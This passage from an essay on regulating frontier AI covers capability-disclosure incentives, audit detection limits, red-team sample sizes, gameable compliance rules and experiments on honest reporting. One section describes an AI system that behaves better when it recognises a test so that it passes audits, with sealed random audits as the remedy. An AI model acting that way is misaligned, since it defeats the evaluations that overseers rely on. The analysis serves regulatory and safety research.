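m × (b₁/(2h) − L),

where m is the reduction in accident probability from a warning, h is the increase from an acceleration, and L is the lab's own loss in an accident. Here that comes to 0.03 × (4/0.08 − 25) = 0.75. If the formula gives a negative number, the best subsidy is zero, and any payment makes an accident more likely. This happens when the lab already has so much to lose that it warns often enough without being paid.

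In the example, a subsidy of more than 2.25 makes public warnings worse than no warnings. This can happen only when an acceleration adds more risk than a warning removes. If defenders could cut the accident probability by 5 points instead of 3, no subsidy could make warnings harmful on balance. Nobody has measured how much risk an acceleration adds or a warning removes for a frontier model. The calculation counts only accidents, so it leaves out any benefit to the public from faster innovation and the public cost of the subsidy.

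### Telling only the defenders

A lab that could warn defenders without its rival finding out would have less reason to stay silent. Ding first compares public warnings with a confidential channel that never leaks. If the confidential channel reaches the same defenders and gives the lab the same return of 2, then 200 of the 1,000 hazardous findings get reported, the rival never accelerates, and the reports avoid six accidents instead of 1.2.

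But a confidential channel will probably reach fewer defenders. If each confidential report lowers the accident probability by 2 percentage points instead of 3, the report is worth 1.75 to the lab under the same subsidy. Labs then make 175 reports and avoid 3.5 accidents. If each report lowers the probability by only half a point, labs avoid about 0.7 accidents in total, and public warnings are safer.

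Labs can often choose between a public warning and a confidential report. With the 2-point confidential channel, an advanced lab gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially but avoids losing 2 if the rival accelerates. If the rival accelerated after more than 0.25/2 = 12.5% of public warnings, every advanced lab would avoid going public, so the rate settles at 12.5%. The less advanced labs issue 75 public warnings, and the advanced labs issue another 75 and make 30 confidential reports. The rival still sees a 50% chance that a public warning came from an advanced lab, but it accelerates only about 19 times instead of 60. Together, the two channels prevent 4.35 accidents.

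The second channel only makes a difference if labs use it. An advanced lab loses 1 on average through acceleration when public warnings are its only option, so a confidential report worth less than 1 would attract nobody. The regulator should also pay the same subsidy for both kinds of report. The gap between them then stays at 0.25 and acceleration at 12.5%, however generous the subsidy, which removes the risk of paying too much. (There is a second equilibrium here too, in which every lab that reports does so confidentially. It avoids 3.5 accidents.)

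*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a channel for reporting dangerous AI capabilities to those who can defend against them. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts and on practice in cybersecurity, where a person who discovers a flaw often tells those who can fix it before telling the public. Developers, outside evaluators and independent researchers would report to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to defenders, such as the agencies responsible for cybersecurity or public health. The paper estimates that the coordinator would need about $8 million a year at first to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

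One of their scenarios anticipated Mythos Preview quite closely. A company finds, partway through training, that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, and federal agencies use the model to find these flaws and get them fixed. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted secrecy mainly so that attackers wouldn't learn of a capability before defenders were ready. But their proposal counts AI companies among the defenders, and these companies may need a report to check whether their own models have the same capability. A rival that receives the report learns from it just as it would from a public warning, so Ding's results for confidential channels no longer apply. Anthropic's partners in April included Google, which builds competing models. Removing the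 reporting company's name, as Kolt and colleagues proposed, might not help much, because O'Brien and colleagues expected most early reports to come from five to ten companies.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes another way to deal with the rival. When a developer's model fails a set of evaluations, the developer pauses some of its work, and other developers are told and pause related work too. Telling them would do no harm if they kept to the agreement, but they would have to pause just when, in Ding's model, they may have the most to gain by speeding up.

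### Penalties, audits and published benchmarks

Ding's model has no penalties or audits, but its equations imply their effects. A lab compares warning with staying silent, so an expected penalty of 1 for silence affects its choice as much as a subsidy of 1 for warning. A weakly enforced duty to publish warnings would therefore have the same effect as moving down the subsidy table. Labs would warn more often, and acceleration would be more likely after each warning.

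Under a fully enforced duty, labs would publish all 1,000 hazardous findings. The rival would know that 60% came from advanced labs and would accelerate every time. Defenders would prevent 30 accidents, but the accelerations would cause 40. If the same reports went only to defenders, they would still prevent 30 accidents, and the reports would cause none. This comparison depends heavily on the assumed 3- and 4-percentage-point changes in accident risk, but it gives a regulator a reason for confidentiality beyond sparing developers a cost.

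Public reporting would also be harder to enforce. A developer's losses when rivals accelerate are part of r, and the most advanced developers lose the most, so a regulator would have to audit more often to get them to report.

The model rules out false reports, so a lab with no evidence can't invent a hazard, although a real company might exaggerate one to impress investors. The model also assumes that the lab has already done its testing, so it can't show whether a reward for warnings would lead the lab to test more thoroughly. Finally, it assumes that a rival learns about progress only from the warning. A developer that publishes its benchmark scores anyway has little left to reveal, so the effect should be strongest for AI models whose existence is still secret.

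Ding notes that news of the lab's lead would instead discourage the rival if the lead were too large to overcome. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. More direct evidence on how competitors react to a disclosed fault comes from other industries.

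### What rivals need to see in order to slow down

Keeping rivals uninformed also has disadvantages. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an early model of an AI race, found that giving the competing teams more information increased the danger, which fits Ding's result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that beyond a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. But the competitors in these models choose only once, so none can slow down in response to seeing another do so.

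*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and safety research moves at 60% of racing speed. If both firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 6% a year. Racing together therefore adds four percentage points of growth, so both firms do better at the slower speed if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 4% a year.

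Each firm could still gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high. Pacing works because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to notice and respond. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, one that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

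*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, looks at firms that can't restart once they stop. If a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, which in the model makes disaster certain. But faster detection doesn't always help. When firms only partly trust each other, it can tempt each to let the other stop first and wait for confirmation before following.

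Ding groups *The Simple Game Theory of AI Race* by Biais, Landier and Vives (2026) with such work, as a model in which limits on what firms can observe affect how much risk they take. That model takes those limits as given. Ding's contribution is to let the lab that holds the evidence choose what others see.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different information. Ding's rival reacts to news that another lab has progressed further than expected, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to know whether the other is still racing. A regulator could restrict hazard reports to developers and defenders and still let rivals verify that everyone was keeping to an agreed pace. It couldn't keep the two kinds of information completely separate, since rivals may guess what a lab found if it suddenly halts a training run.

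## What an audit of an AI model can establish

A regulator that collects capability reports, whether public or confidential, also has to check them. Most of the economic models discussed so far assume that a check reveals the truth. In Das and colleagues' model, for example, the auditor penalizes every false report it examines. In practice, an auditor of an AI model can miss a dangerous capability that the developer has concealed, or wrongly conclude that an honest developer has concealed one.

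### Missed capabilities and false alarms

When audits can miss a concealed capability, a developer does best by reporting only if

r ≤ p × d × s,

where r is the reporting cost, p the audit rate, d the detection rate and s the maximum sanction. If audits find 80% of concealed capabilities, the regulator in the running example has to audit 100/(0.8 × 400) = 31.25% of silent developers, compared with 25% when audits find all of them.

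Now suppose the false alarm rate, f, is 5%. A developer whose model is below the threshold has a 1.6% chance (31.25% × 5%) of losing 400, so it expects to lose 6.25 despite telling the truth. Among the 70 such developers in the example, the regulator would wrongly penalize about one. If every developer with a dangerous model reports it, as the scheme intends, the regulator penalizes only innocent developers.

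The regulator could require a second, independent audit to confirm the first before penalizing a developer. The false alarm rate would then fall from 5% to 0.05² = 0.25%, and the detection rate from 80% to 0.8² = 64%. Because detection is lower, the regulator would have to do a first audit of 39% of silent developers instead of 31%, but an honest developer's expected loss would drop from 6.25 to about 0.4. This works only if the two audits don't make the same mistakes, which they might if both teams used the same tests.

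If developers can leave the regime, for example by moving abroad or withdrawing from a voluntary scheme, false alarms also limit how large a useful penalty can be. Suppose a developer decides whether to take part before it knows how capable its next model will be, and taking part is worth 40 per model, perhaps because it opens up government contracts. An honest developer expects reporting to cost 0.3 × 100 = 30 per model, so it takes part only if false alarms cost it no more than 10 on average. It faces false alarms only when its model is below the threshold, which happens 70% of the time, so the condition is 0.7 × p × f × s ≤ 10. With the audit rate fixed at 31.25%, the penalty has to fall between two limits.

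| False alarm rate | Lowest penalty that deters concealment | Highest penalty at which honest developers stay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 2,286 |
| 5% | 400 | 914 |
| 10% | 400 | 457 |
| 12% | 400 | 381 |

In the last row, no penalty does both. A different audit rate wouldn't help, because it changes both limits in the same proportion. The regulator would need to make audits more accurate, reporting cheaper or taking part more valuable.

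An audit also misses whatever it doesn't examine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from data protection, in which an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and finds 80% of the deficiencies in those 8. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits. If audits of AI developers also had a 32% chance of catching a problem, the regulator in the running example would have to audit 78% of silent developers. It could not rely on later audits to find what the first one missed, because a developer may have finished using a model by then.

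If audits can never find a particular lie, no penalty deters it. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves this for insurance contracts that rely on what the customer reports. If a customer can profit from a false report that the insurer can't detect, the insurer can only improve its checks, stop accepting that report or tolerate the lie.

### How many attempts it takes to find a rare ability

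The detection rate depends partly on how many times the auditor lets the model try. Suppose a model devises a working cyberattack in 1% of its attempts. This may be dangerous, because an attacker can let it try thousands of times and keep the successes. But an auditor who watches 50 independent attempts has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing only failures.

If the success rate is 1%, the auditor needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to harmful outputs. The auditor needs 2,995 attempts if the rate is 0.1%, and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. By the rule of three, an auditor who sees n failures in a row can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n. A test of 520 prompts with no harmful output therefore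 shows only that the rate is probably below 0.6%.

The table applies this to the running example, assuming that concealed models succeed 1% of the time and that one success proves concealment.

| Attempts per audit | Detection rate | Share of silent developers to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | Even 100% is too few |
| 50 | 39% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 200 | 87% | 29% |
| 299 | 95% | 26% |

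If attempts were the only expense, short audits of many developers would be cheapest. Auditing 63% of the 70 honest developers with 50 attempts each takes about 2,200 attempts, compared with 5,500 for the 299-attempt audits. But audits also need staff, negotiations and access to the model. Once these cost as much per audit as about 130 attempts, the longer audits are cheaper.

Both approaches soon fail as abilities become rarer. If the model succeeds 0.1% of the time, an audit of 299 attempts detects the ability in only 26% of cases, and the regulator has to audit 97% of silent developers. If it succeeds 0.01% of the time, even auditing every silent developer would not be enough.

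Someone has to decide how rare a success or failure can be and still matter. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that the main AI risk rules don't give a numerical limit, whereas aviation standards allow flight controls to fail at most once in a billion hours. They propose that an authority first set an acceptable failure probability, and that a statistical test then be used to certify an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. By the rule of three, direct testing would need about three billion trials without a failure to support a limit as strict as aviation's. Their method also covers only random disturbances, not what a deliberate attacker could achieve, which matters most for misuse.

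### Why real attempts count for less

The calculation assumes independent attempts, but test designers often write many variations of the same prompt. If 299 attempts come in groups of 25 similar ones, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 88 independent attempts, though Kaur warns that this conversion is approximate. The detection rate then falls from 95% to about 59%. A hundred prompts from an expert who bases each one on the response to the last count as one trial by this standard.

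Readers can't always make this correction from published results. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. Kaur notes that readers therefore can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

Testing a model too weakly, called under-elicitation, also lowers the detection rate. Suppose the model succeeds in 1% of attempts with good tools but in only 0.2% with the auditor's. An audit of 299 attempts has a 45% chance of detecting the capability, and the regulator has to audit 56% of silent developers instead of 26%. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which, for some tasks, better elicitation changed the results much more than a newer version of the model did. An auditor who makes many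 attempts with poor tools may miss a capability that the developer knows about.

Better audit tools also produce more false alarms if the regulator treats every unreported capability they reveal as concealment. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so outsiders with better methods may find capabilities that the developer honestly missed. The paper recommends that developers disclose the conditions under which they tested. An auditor could then repeat the developer's test before trying a stronger one, which would help to distinguish a false report from a weak but honest test.

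An auditor can measure how well its methods work by trying them on models whose capabilities it knows. Suppose 30% of models have a dangerous capability, and a test for it is positive for 90% of those models but also for 10% of harmless ones. A negative result then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to 4.5%. If the test were positive for 85% of harmless models, a negative result would lower that chance only to 22%. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build reference models with a known capability, but that almost none report how often their tests succeed on them.

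### The verification tax

Testing can also become harder as models improve. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) studies calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right nine times out of ten when its stated confidence is 90%. An auditor needs questions that the model gets wrong to check its calibration, and a better model gets fewer wrong.

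Wang proves that no method can detect miscalibration when the number of test questions multiplied by the model's error rate is well below 1. For a model with a 1% error rate, this limit is around 100 questions. Measuring the miscalibration precisely enough to be useful takes far more. If the margin of error has to shrink in proportion to the error rate, a drop in the error rate from 10% to 1% multiplies the number of questions needed by 100, or by only 10 if the auditor can choose each question based on the earlier answers. Wang also proves that, in the worst case, a model's assessment of itself provides no information about its calibration unless there are correct answers to compare against.

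These results are theorems, and Wang checked their predictions on six language models and five benchmarks. They concern calibration, so they don't directly show how much testing it takes to find a dangerous capability. Better models make that search easier in one respect, because an auditor will see an ability within a few attempts if the model succeeds half the time. The tax is more relevant to a model that has only just acquired an ability and rarely succeeds, and to a safeguard that rarely fails, since an auditor has to find the failures to measure them.

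*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty with severe behaviours, which may be too rare for an auditor to sample directly. Access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can help. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) requires the weights to build a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which is then used to estimate, with fewer samples, how often the original produces harmful outputs. A developer that lets outsiders query its model but withholds the weights may therefore make rare harmful outputs much harder to measure. For calibration, however, Wang finds that access to the weights helps only in special cases.

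### Rules that a mixture of models can pass

The wording of a rule can make it unenforceable even with more data. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows which rules a regulator can enforce by making it unprofitable for companies with non-compliant models to enter the market.

In one mechanism, a company pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence caps what the company can charge for its service, depending on the model's test results. Suppose the fee is 15, and a licence allows revenue of 250 if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. If non-compliant models pass at most 6% of the time, a company with such a model can expect revenue of at most 0.06 × 250 = 15, so it can't expect a profit after paying the fee. A company whose compliant model passes 90% of the time can expect revenue of 225.

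The menu has to meet two conditions.

- **Obedience:** no company with a non-compliant model can expect to get back more than its fee, whichever licence it chooses.
- **Feasibility:** every company with a compliant model can find a licence from which it expects to get back more than its fee.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists if and only if the non-compliant evidence distributions form a closed, convex set. An evidence distribution is the pattern of results a model would produce over many tests. The set is convex if mixing any two non-compliant patterns gives another non-compliant pattern. It is closed if it includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant.

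A checklist of thresholds typically breaks this condition. Suppose a model is non-compliant if it succeeds on at least 50% of a set of dangerous biology tasks or at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Model A succeeds on 80% of the biology tasks and 10% of the hacking tasks, and model B does the reverse, so both are non-compliant. But if a company sends each query to A or B with equal probability, the combined service succeeds on 45% of each kind of task and passes.

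No menu of licences can fix this. A licence pays according to the test results, so its expected payment to the mixture is the average of its payments to A and B. If neither A nor B can recover the fee, the mixture can't either. But a single model that succeeds on 45% of both kinds of task complies with the rule and produces the same results as the mixture, so the regulator can't exclude the mixture without also excluding the compliant model. This matters because the company with the mixture still has a model with an 80% success rate in biology, which it could use internally or which could be stolen.

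Either threshold would work alone, because if two models both reach 50% on biology, so does any mixture of them. The checklist fails because a model can be non-compliant in two ways, and mixing a model of each kind can produce a compliant one.

The regulator can close the gap by treating every such mixture as non-compliant. In this example, the two success rates would have to total less than 50%. This rule excludes the mixture of A and B, but it also excludes an honest model with a 30% success rate on each kind of task. Singh and colleagues also suggest replacing the checklist with a single weighted score, which meets the condition but lets a good result on one test make up for a bad one on another.

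The paper's experiments illustrate the theorem on a small scale. In a simulation, a regulator that tested a company's results against three forbidden patterns separately granted a licence to an even mixture of all three, while a regulator that tested against every mixture did not. In an experiment with image classifiers for birds, the compliant model earned the maximum revenue, and the non-compliant one never earned back its fee. The theorem assumes that companies know how their own models will perform and care only about expected profit.

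### Truthful declarations and sealed audits

A test can also mislead if it covers the wrong uses. The squared penalty in *Conformance as a Distribution* discourages companies from misreporting how their systems are used. It is a proper scoring rule, which gives the truth the best expected score. But the paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, no finite penalty makes the exact truth the best choice.

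A company can gain from a small lie even when a large one would leave it worse off, because the expected penalty grows with the square of the lie. Suppose a system has two contexts, the penalty scale is 400, and each percentage point the company moves from the risky context to the safe one is worth 0.5 to it because certification becomes more likely. A lie of 10 points gains the company 5 but carries an expected penalty of 400 × 2 × 0.1² = 8. A lie of 1 point gains it 0.5 and carries an expected penalty of only 0.08. The company does best by lying by about 3 points.

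DeVadoss also simulated 500 hypothetical deployments. Without a penalty, companies declared their uses truthfully in only 2% of cases, and 46% of the deployments that should have failed were certified. With a penalty scale ten times the value of certification, 88% of declarations were truthful, and only 0.2% of the deployments that should have failed were certified, about the same share as if every company had told the truth. A regulator may therefore not need perfect honesty, as long as the remaining lies are too small to hide much danger.

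The paper's second mechanism deals with AI systems that behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose the rules allow a failure rate of 5%, and a system fails 6% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test but avoids 60% of those failures when it does. It would pass an audit of 400 tests 74% of the time if it recognised all of them, and 9% of the time if it recognised half.

The auditor can fix this by choosing a random sample of real uses in advance, publishing a sealed commitment to it, and revealing the sample only afterwards. The system can't distinguish the uses that count from the rest, so its chance of passing falls to 0.2%. These figures are exact calculations for a hypothetical system. Like the penalty on declarations, sealed audits can't reveal an ability that nobody has used yet.

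### Paying auditors to look hard

Auditors need a reason to pay for good methods. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) studies how a government should pay private auditors when it can't tell thorough ones from careless ones. In the model, thorough auditing costs one unit more than careless auditing. A thorough auditor detects 60% of unsafe conduct, and a careless one detects none. AI companies see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how safely to behave.

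Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. Companies with thorough auditors behave safely, so those auditors catch nobody and lose 1, while careless auditors break even. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because thorough auditors still have nobody to catch. This resembles the uncommitted inspector's problem, since deterring unsafe behavior removes the reward for inspecting.

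Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor 1.2 and taking the money back from those that miss unsafe conduct. A thorough auditor whose clients behave safely then gains 0.2 after costs, while a careless one loses its payment and gains nothing. In this version of the model, any payment above 1 makes thorough auditing the better choice.

That result comes from an equilibrium calculation. Bova et al. also simulated 50 auditors and 50 AI companies that imitate their more successful peers. Bounties had almost no effect on safety. The refundable payment led to many thorough auditors and less unsafe conduct, but some auditors grew careless again once companies were behaving well. An earlier field trial in Gujarat, India, gives better evidence about auditors' pay than a simulation can, though it involved industrial pollution.

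The scheme also requires the government to discover, at least sometimes, unsafe conduct that an auditor missed. If nobody discovers a dangerous capability, an auditor that carelessly missed it keeps its payment. Paying auditors also helped less when Bova et al. reduced the number of AI companies in their model from 50 to 10, which is closer to the number at the frontier.

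## What controlled experiments found about honest reporting

In an experiment, researchers can set the cost of reporting, the chance of an audit and the penalty, and can often see the truth that participants may hide. They can therefore test whether people report when reporting costs less than the expected penalty for concealment, and otherwise hide the truth, as most of the models assume. The participants have mostly been students, factories and taxpayers, so the results are better evidence about this assumption than about AI developers.

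### Silence and outright lies

A developer can conceal a capability by filing a false report or by saying nothing. Friesen and Gangadharan (2012), in *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, tested whether people treat the two differently. They had 115 participants, mostly undergraduates, run an imaginary business for 30 rounds. In each round a participant chose how likely an accident would be, and safer choices earned less. An inspector visited half the time and fined the participant $15 if there had been an accident.

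From the eleventh round, participants could report an accident and pay $12 for certain. The experimenters asked 59 of them whether they wanted to report. The other 56 had to file a report in every round, so after an accident they had to either admit it or deny it.

The experimenters set the payoffs so that lying would, on average, leave participants with more money. Hiding an accident cost $7.50 on average, which is $4.50 less than reporting it. The inspector would have had to visit 80% of the time (12/15) to remove this advantage. Even a moderately risk-averse participant would have gained more than $3 by hiding an accident, except after the safest choice, which almost nobody made.

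Standard theory predicts no difference between the two groups, because the payments are the same. Anyone who reports pays $12, and anyone who doesn't has an even chance of paying $15, whether they kept quiet or lied. A participant who cared only about money would never report in either group.

Participants reported 20% of accidents when a report was compulsory and 10% when it was voluntary. Only five people (4%) reported every accident, all of them in the compulsory group, and 47% of participants reported none. The gap is somewhat uncertain, because in a simple comparison chance alone would produce one this large about 9% of the time. A regression on the individual decisions also put the gap at about 10 percentage points, with stronger statistical support.

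Friesen and Gangadharan conclude that people dislike lying outright more than withholding the truth. They also suggest that participants who didn't have to file anything may have treated silence as the default, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a regulator might get a few more honest reports by requiring every developer to state in writing whether its model is above the threshold, instead of asking only those above it to report.

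The same participants were much more honest in another task. They solved number puzzles and paid themselves from an envelope of coins after the experimenters had promised not to check until everyone had left. Two thirds took no more than they had earned. On average, participants took only 16% of what they could have stolen, yet they hid 85% of their accidents.

*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined data from 72 studies of more than 32,000 participants in 43 countries. In a typical study, people roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of the money they could have gained by lying, and raising the stakes as much as 500-fold made little difference.

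These games had no audits or fines, which may be why people behaved so differently from the students with accidents to report. Friesen and Gangadharan think people find a false report easier to excuse than taking money. A fine may also make concealment feel like an ordinary gamble. If so, honesty in games without audits or fines is a poor guide to how people behave under a regulator.

Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why people hold back from lying. The results best fit the explanation that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Participants lied less when the experimenter could see the true result, even though nobody would punish them. They lied more when a lie was plausible. Raising the true share of high-paying results from 10% to 60% increased the share of people who lied by almost 30 percentage points.

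If this carries over to developers, they will find it easiest to falsely claim that a model is below a threshold when most models really are below it. In the running example, 70% are, so a false denial would not stand out, and it would stand out even less for a rarer danger. Even without a fine, lying would be less attractive if an outside evaluator might later reveal the truth.

### A gradual response to the cost of reporting

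The models predict an abrupt switch from concealment to reporting once reporting is cheaper. *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005) tested this with 180 students in a similar production game. Audits took place 60% of the time and led to a $2.50 fine if there had been an accident, so hiding one cost $1.50 on average.

Every student played under seven sets of rules. In six, they could report accidents for a reduced fine, and in three of those six they first had to pay 20 cents to learn whether an accident had happened. They chose whether to report before they knew if an accident had happened, so nobody had to lie.

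| Fine for a reported accident | Cost of finding out | Students who chose to report | Expected accidents | Expected audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting allowed | – | – | 92 | 108 |
| $2.35 | Free | 21% | 83 | 96 |
| $1.50 | Free | 44% | 91 | 82 |
| $0.97 | Free | 65% | 112 | 61 |
| $1.50 | $0.20 | 37% | 86 | 86 |
| $0.97 | $0.20 | 52% | 99 | 73 |
| $0.60 | $0.20 | 74% | 119 | 51 |

The $1.50 fine with free information satisfies Kaplow and Shavell's condition because it equals the expected penalty for hiding an accident. As they predicted, allowing students to report at this fine left the number of accidents almost unchanged and reduced audits by about a quarter. But only 44% of students reported, whereas the model assumes that everyone does when the fine equals the expected penalty.

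Students also split at the other fines, where one choice was cheaper on average. At $0.97, reporting cost about a third less than staying silent, yet 35% of students stayed silent. At $2.35, reporting cost more, yet 21% reported. Murphy and Stranlund suspect that some students disliked risk and others enjoyed it, but they didn't measure this. Risk aversion would have to be extreme to explain paying a certain $2.35 to avoid a 60% chance of losing $2.50, so honesty or confusion may also have played a part.

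Under the formula, all 30 developers with dangerous models in the running example should report once the audit rate is just above 25%. If developers responded like these students, about 13 would report at that rate, 6 at an audit rate of 16%, and 19 or 20 at 39%. This assumes that only the ratio of the reporting cost to the expected penalty matters. Companies that employ lawyers to compare the reporting cost with the expected penalty may come closer to the formula, but a regulator should still audit well above the calculated minimum.

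The experiment also supports the concern that testing costs reduce disclosure. With a reporting fine of $1.50, charging 20 cents for information lowered the share of students who chose to report from 44% to 37%. With a reporting fine of $0.97, the charge lowered the share from 65% to 52%. An audit led to the full fine even if the student had not known about the accident.

Lowering the fine for reported accidents from $1.50 to $0.97 also raised the expected number of accidents from 91 to 112, because students who planned to report took less care. Friesen and Gangadharan's participants also became less careful once they could report. They chose an option that made an accident certain in 33% of the later rounds, compared with 23% of the first ten. This is puzzling, since reporting cost them more than hiding. But the rounds with reporting always came last, so the order may explain the change.

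These results are consistent with the prediction that too much leniency leads developers to build more dangerous models. The comparison is loose, however, because an accident in the laboratory was an unwanted side effect that participants could pay to avoid, while a dangerous capability may be inseparable from the useful one a developer set out to build.

### Auditors who don't depend on the companies they audit

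Like an AI developer, an auditor may have reasons to hide what it finds. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to change auditors' incentives in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. The plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

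Duflo and colleagues had engineering colleges remeasure the same pollutants at some of the plants. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell there. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

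The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them had a different system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the rechecks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

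Under the new auditing system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Better auditors can't explain the drop, because auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants released cleaner water. The size of this effect is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

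The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up fewer than 10% of its actions when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Plants seem to have reduced pollution where an honest audit was likely to lead to a serious penalty, as the models predict. An AI regulator with excellent auditors but weak sanctions should therefore expect little change in what developers do.

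Because the reform made several changes at once, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as pay for accuracy began, but the researchers didn't randomize that change separately. They also doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the rechecks, since an auditor could have kept the extra money without reporting more accurately. AI proposals differ on who should pay the auditors, but a regulator that changed only that could not count on getting the same results as Gujarat.

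The reform also did nothing about plants that submitted no audit, which made up between 26% and 36% of each group in each year of the trial. Some of these plants had closed or disputed that the rules covered them, but others risked a penalty. The evidence suggests that, under the old system, the plants that didn't submit audits included especially dirty ones. An AI regulator that made audits more accurate would likewise need to pursue developers that filed nothing.

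### Information that somebody else also reports

A regulator needs to rely less on honesty if someone else reports the same facts. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied this in an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

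In the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the evasion rate was 0.3% for income that third parties, such as employers, also reported to the tax authority, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Since third parties reported 95% of all income, these rates imply that people evaded tax on about 2% of income overall. A summary of the study, NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), attributes the low total more to third-party reporting than to any moral reluctance to cheat.

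This may be consistent with the evidence that people dislike lying. The 37% is a share of income, not of people, so a minority of large evaders could account for much of it. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to types of income, so those with income that nobody else reports may differ from other taxpayers in other ways.

The audits and letters were assigned at random, so the evidence about their effects is stronger. Kleven and colleagues found that people whom the authority had audited reported substantially more of this income the following year, presumably because they now thought detection more likely. The threatening letters also raised reported income, and letters that gave a higher probability of an audit raised it more. These results support the models' basic premise that the expected chance of an audit affects honesty. They also suggest that an inspector who commits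 to an audit rate should announce it.

A developer's test results are like income that only the taxpayer reports. A cloud provider could tell a regulator how much computing power a developer had used, but that gives only a rough idea of what the resulting model can do. An evaluator inside the company could report test results independently. But if the developer chooses the evaluator, controls its access and can end the arrangement, the evaluator is in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the reform.

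### How far the results apply to AI developers

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) simulated AI regulation directly, with language models playing a developer, a regulator and a user. The developer could comply with safety rules or break them, the regulator could enforce them or not, and the user could trust the AI product or reject it. In some games, users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation.

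The results depended heavily on which language model played the roles. In single-round games, letting users judge the regulator's reputation made agents based on GPT-4o more trusting and compliant. With the same payoffs, agents based on Mistral Large mostly stopped trusting and complying. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that the agents mixed the payoffs with patterns from their training data. A newer model might play the game better, but it still wouldn't have investors, rivals or a risk of prosecution. Such simulations can help researchers find weaknesses in a proposed rule before testing it on people, but they are weak evidence about what a real company would do.

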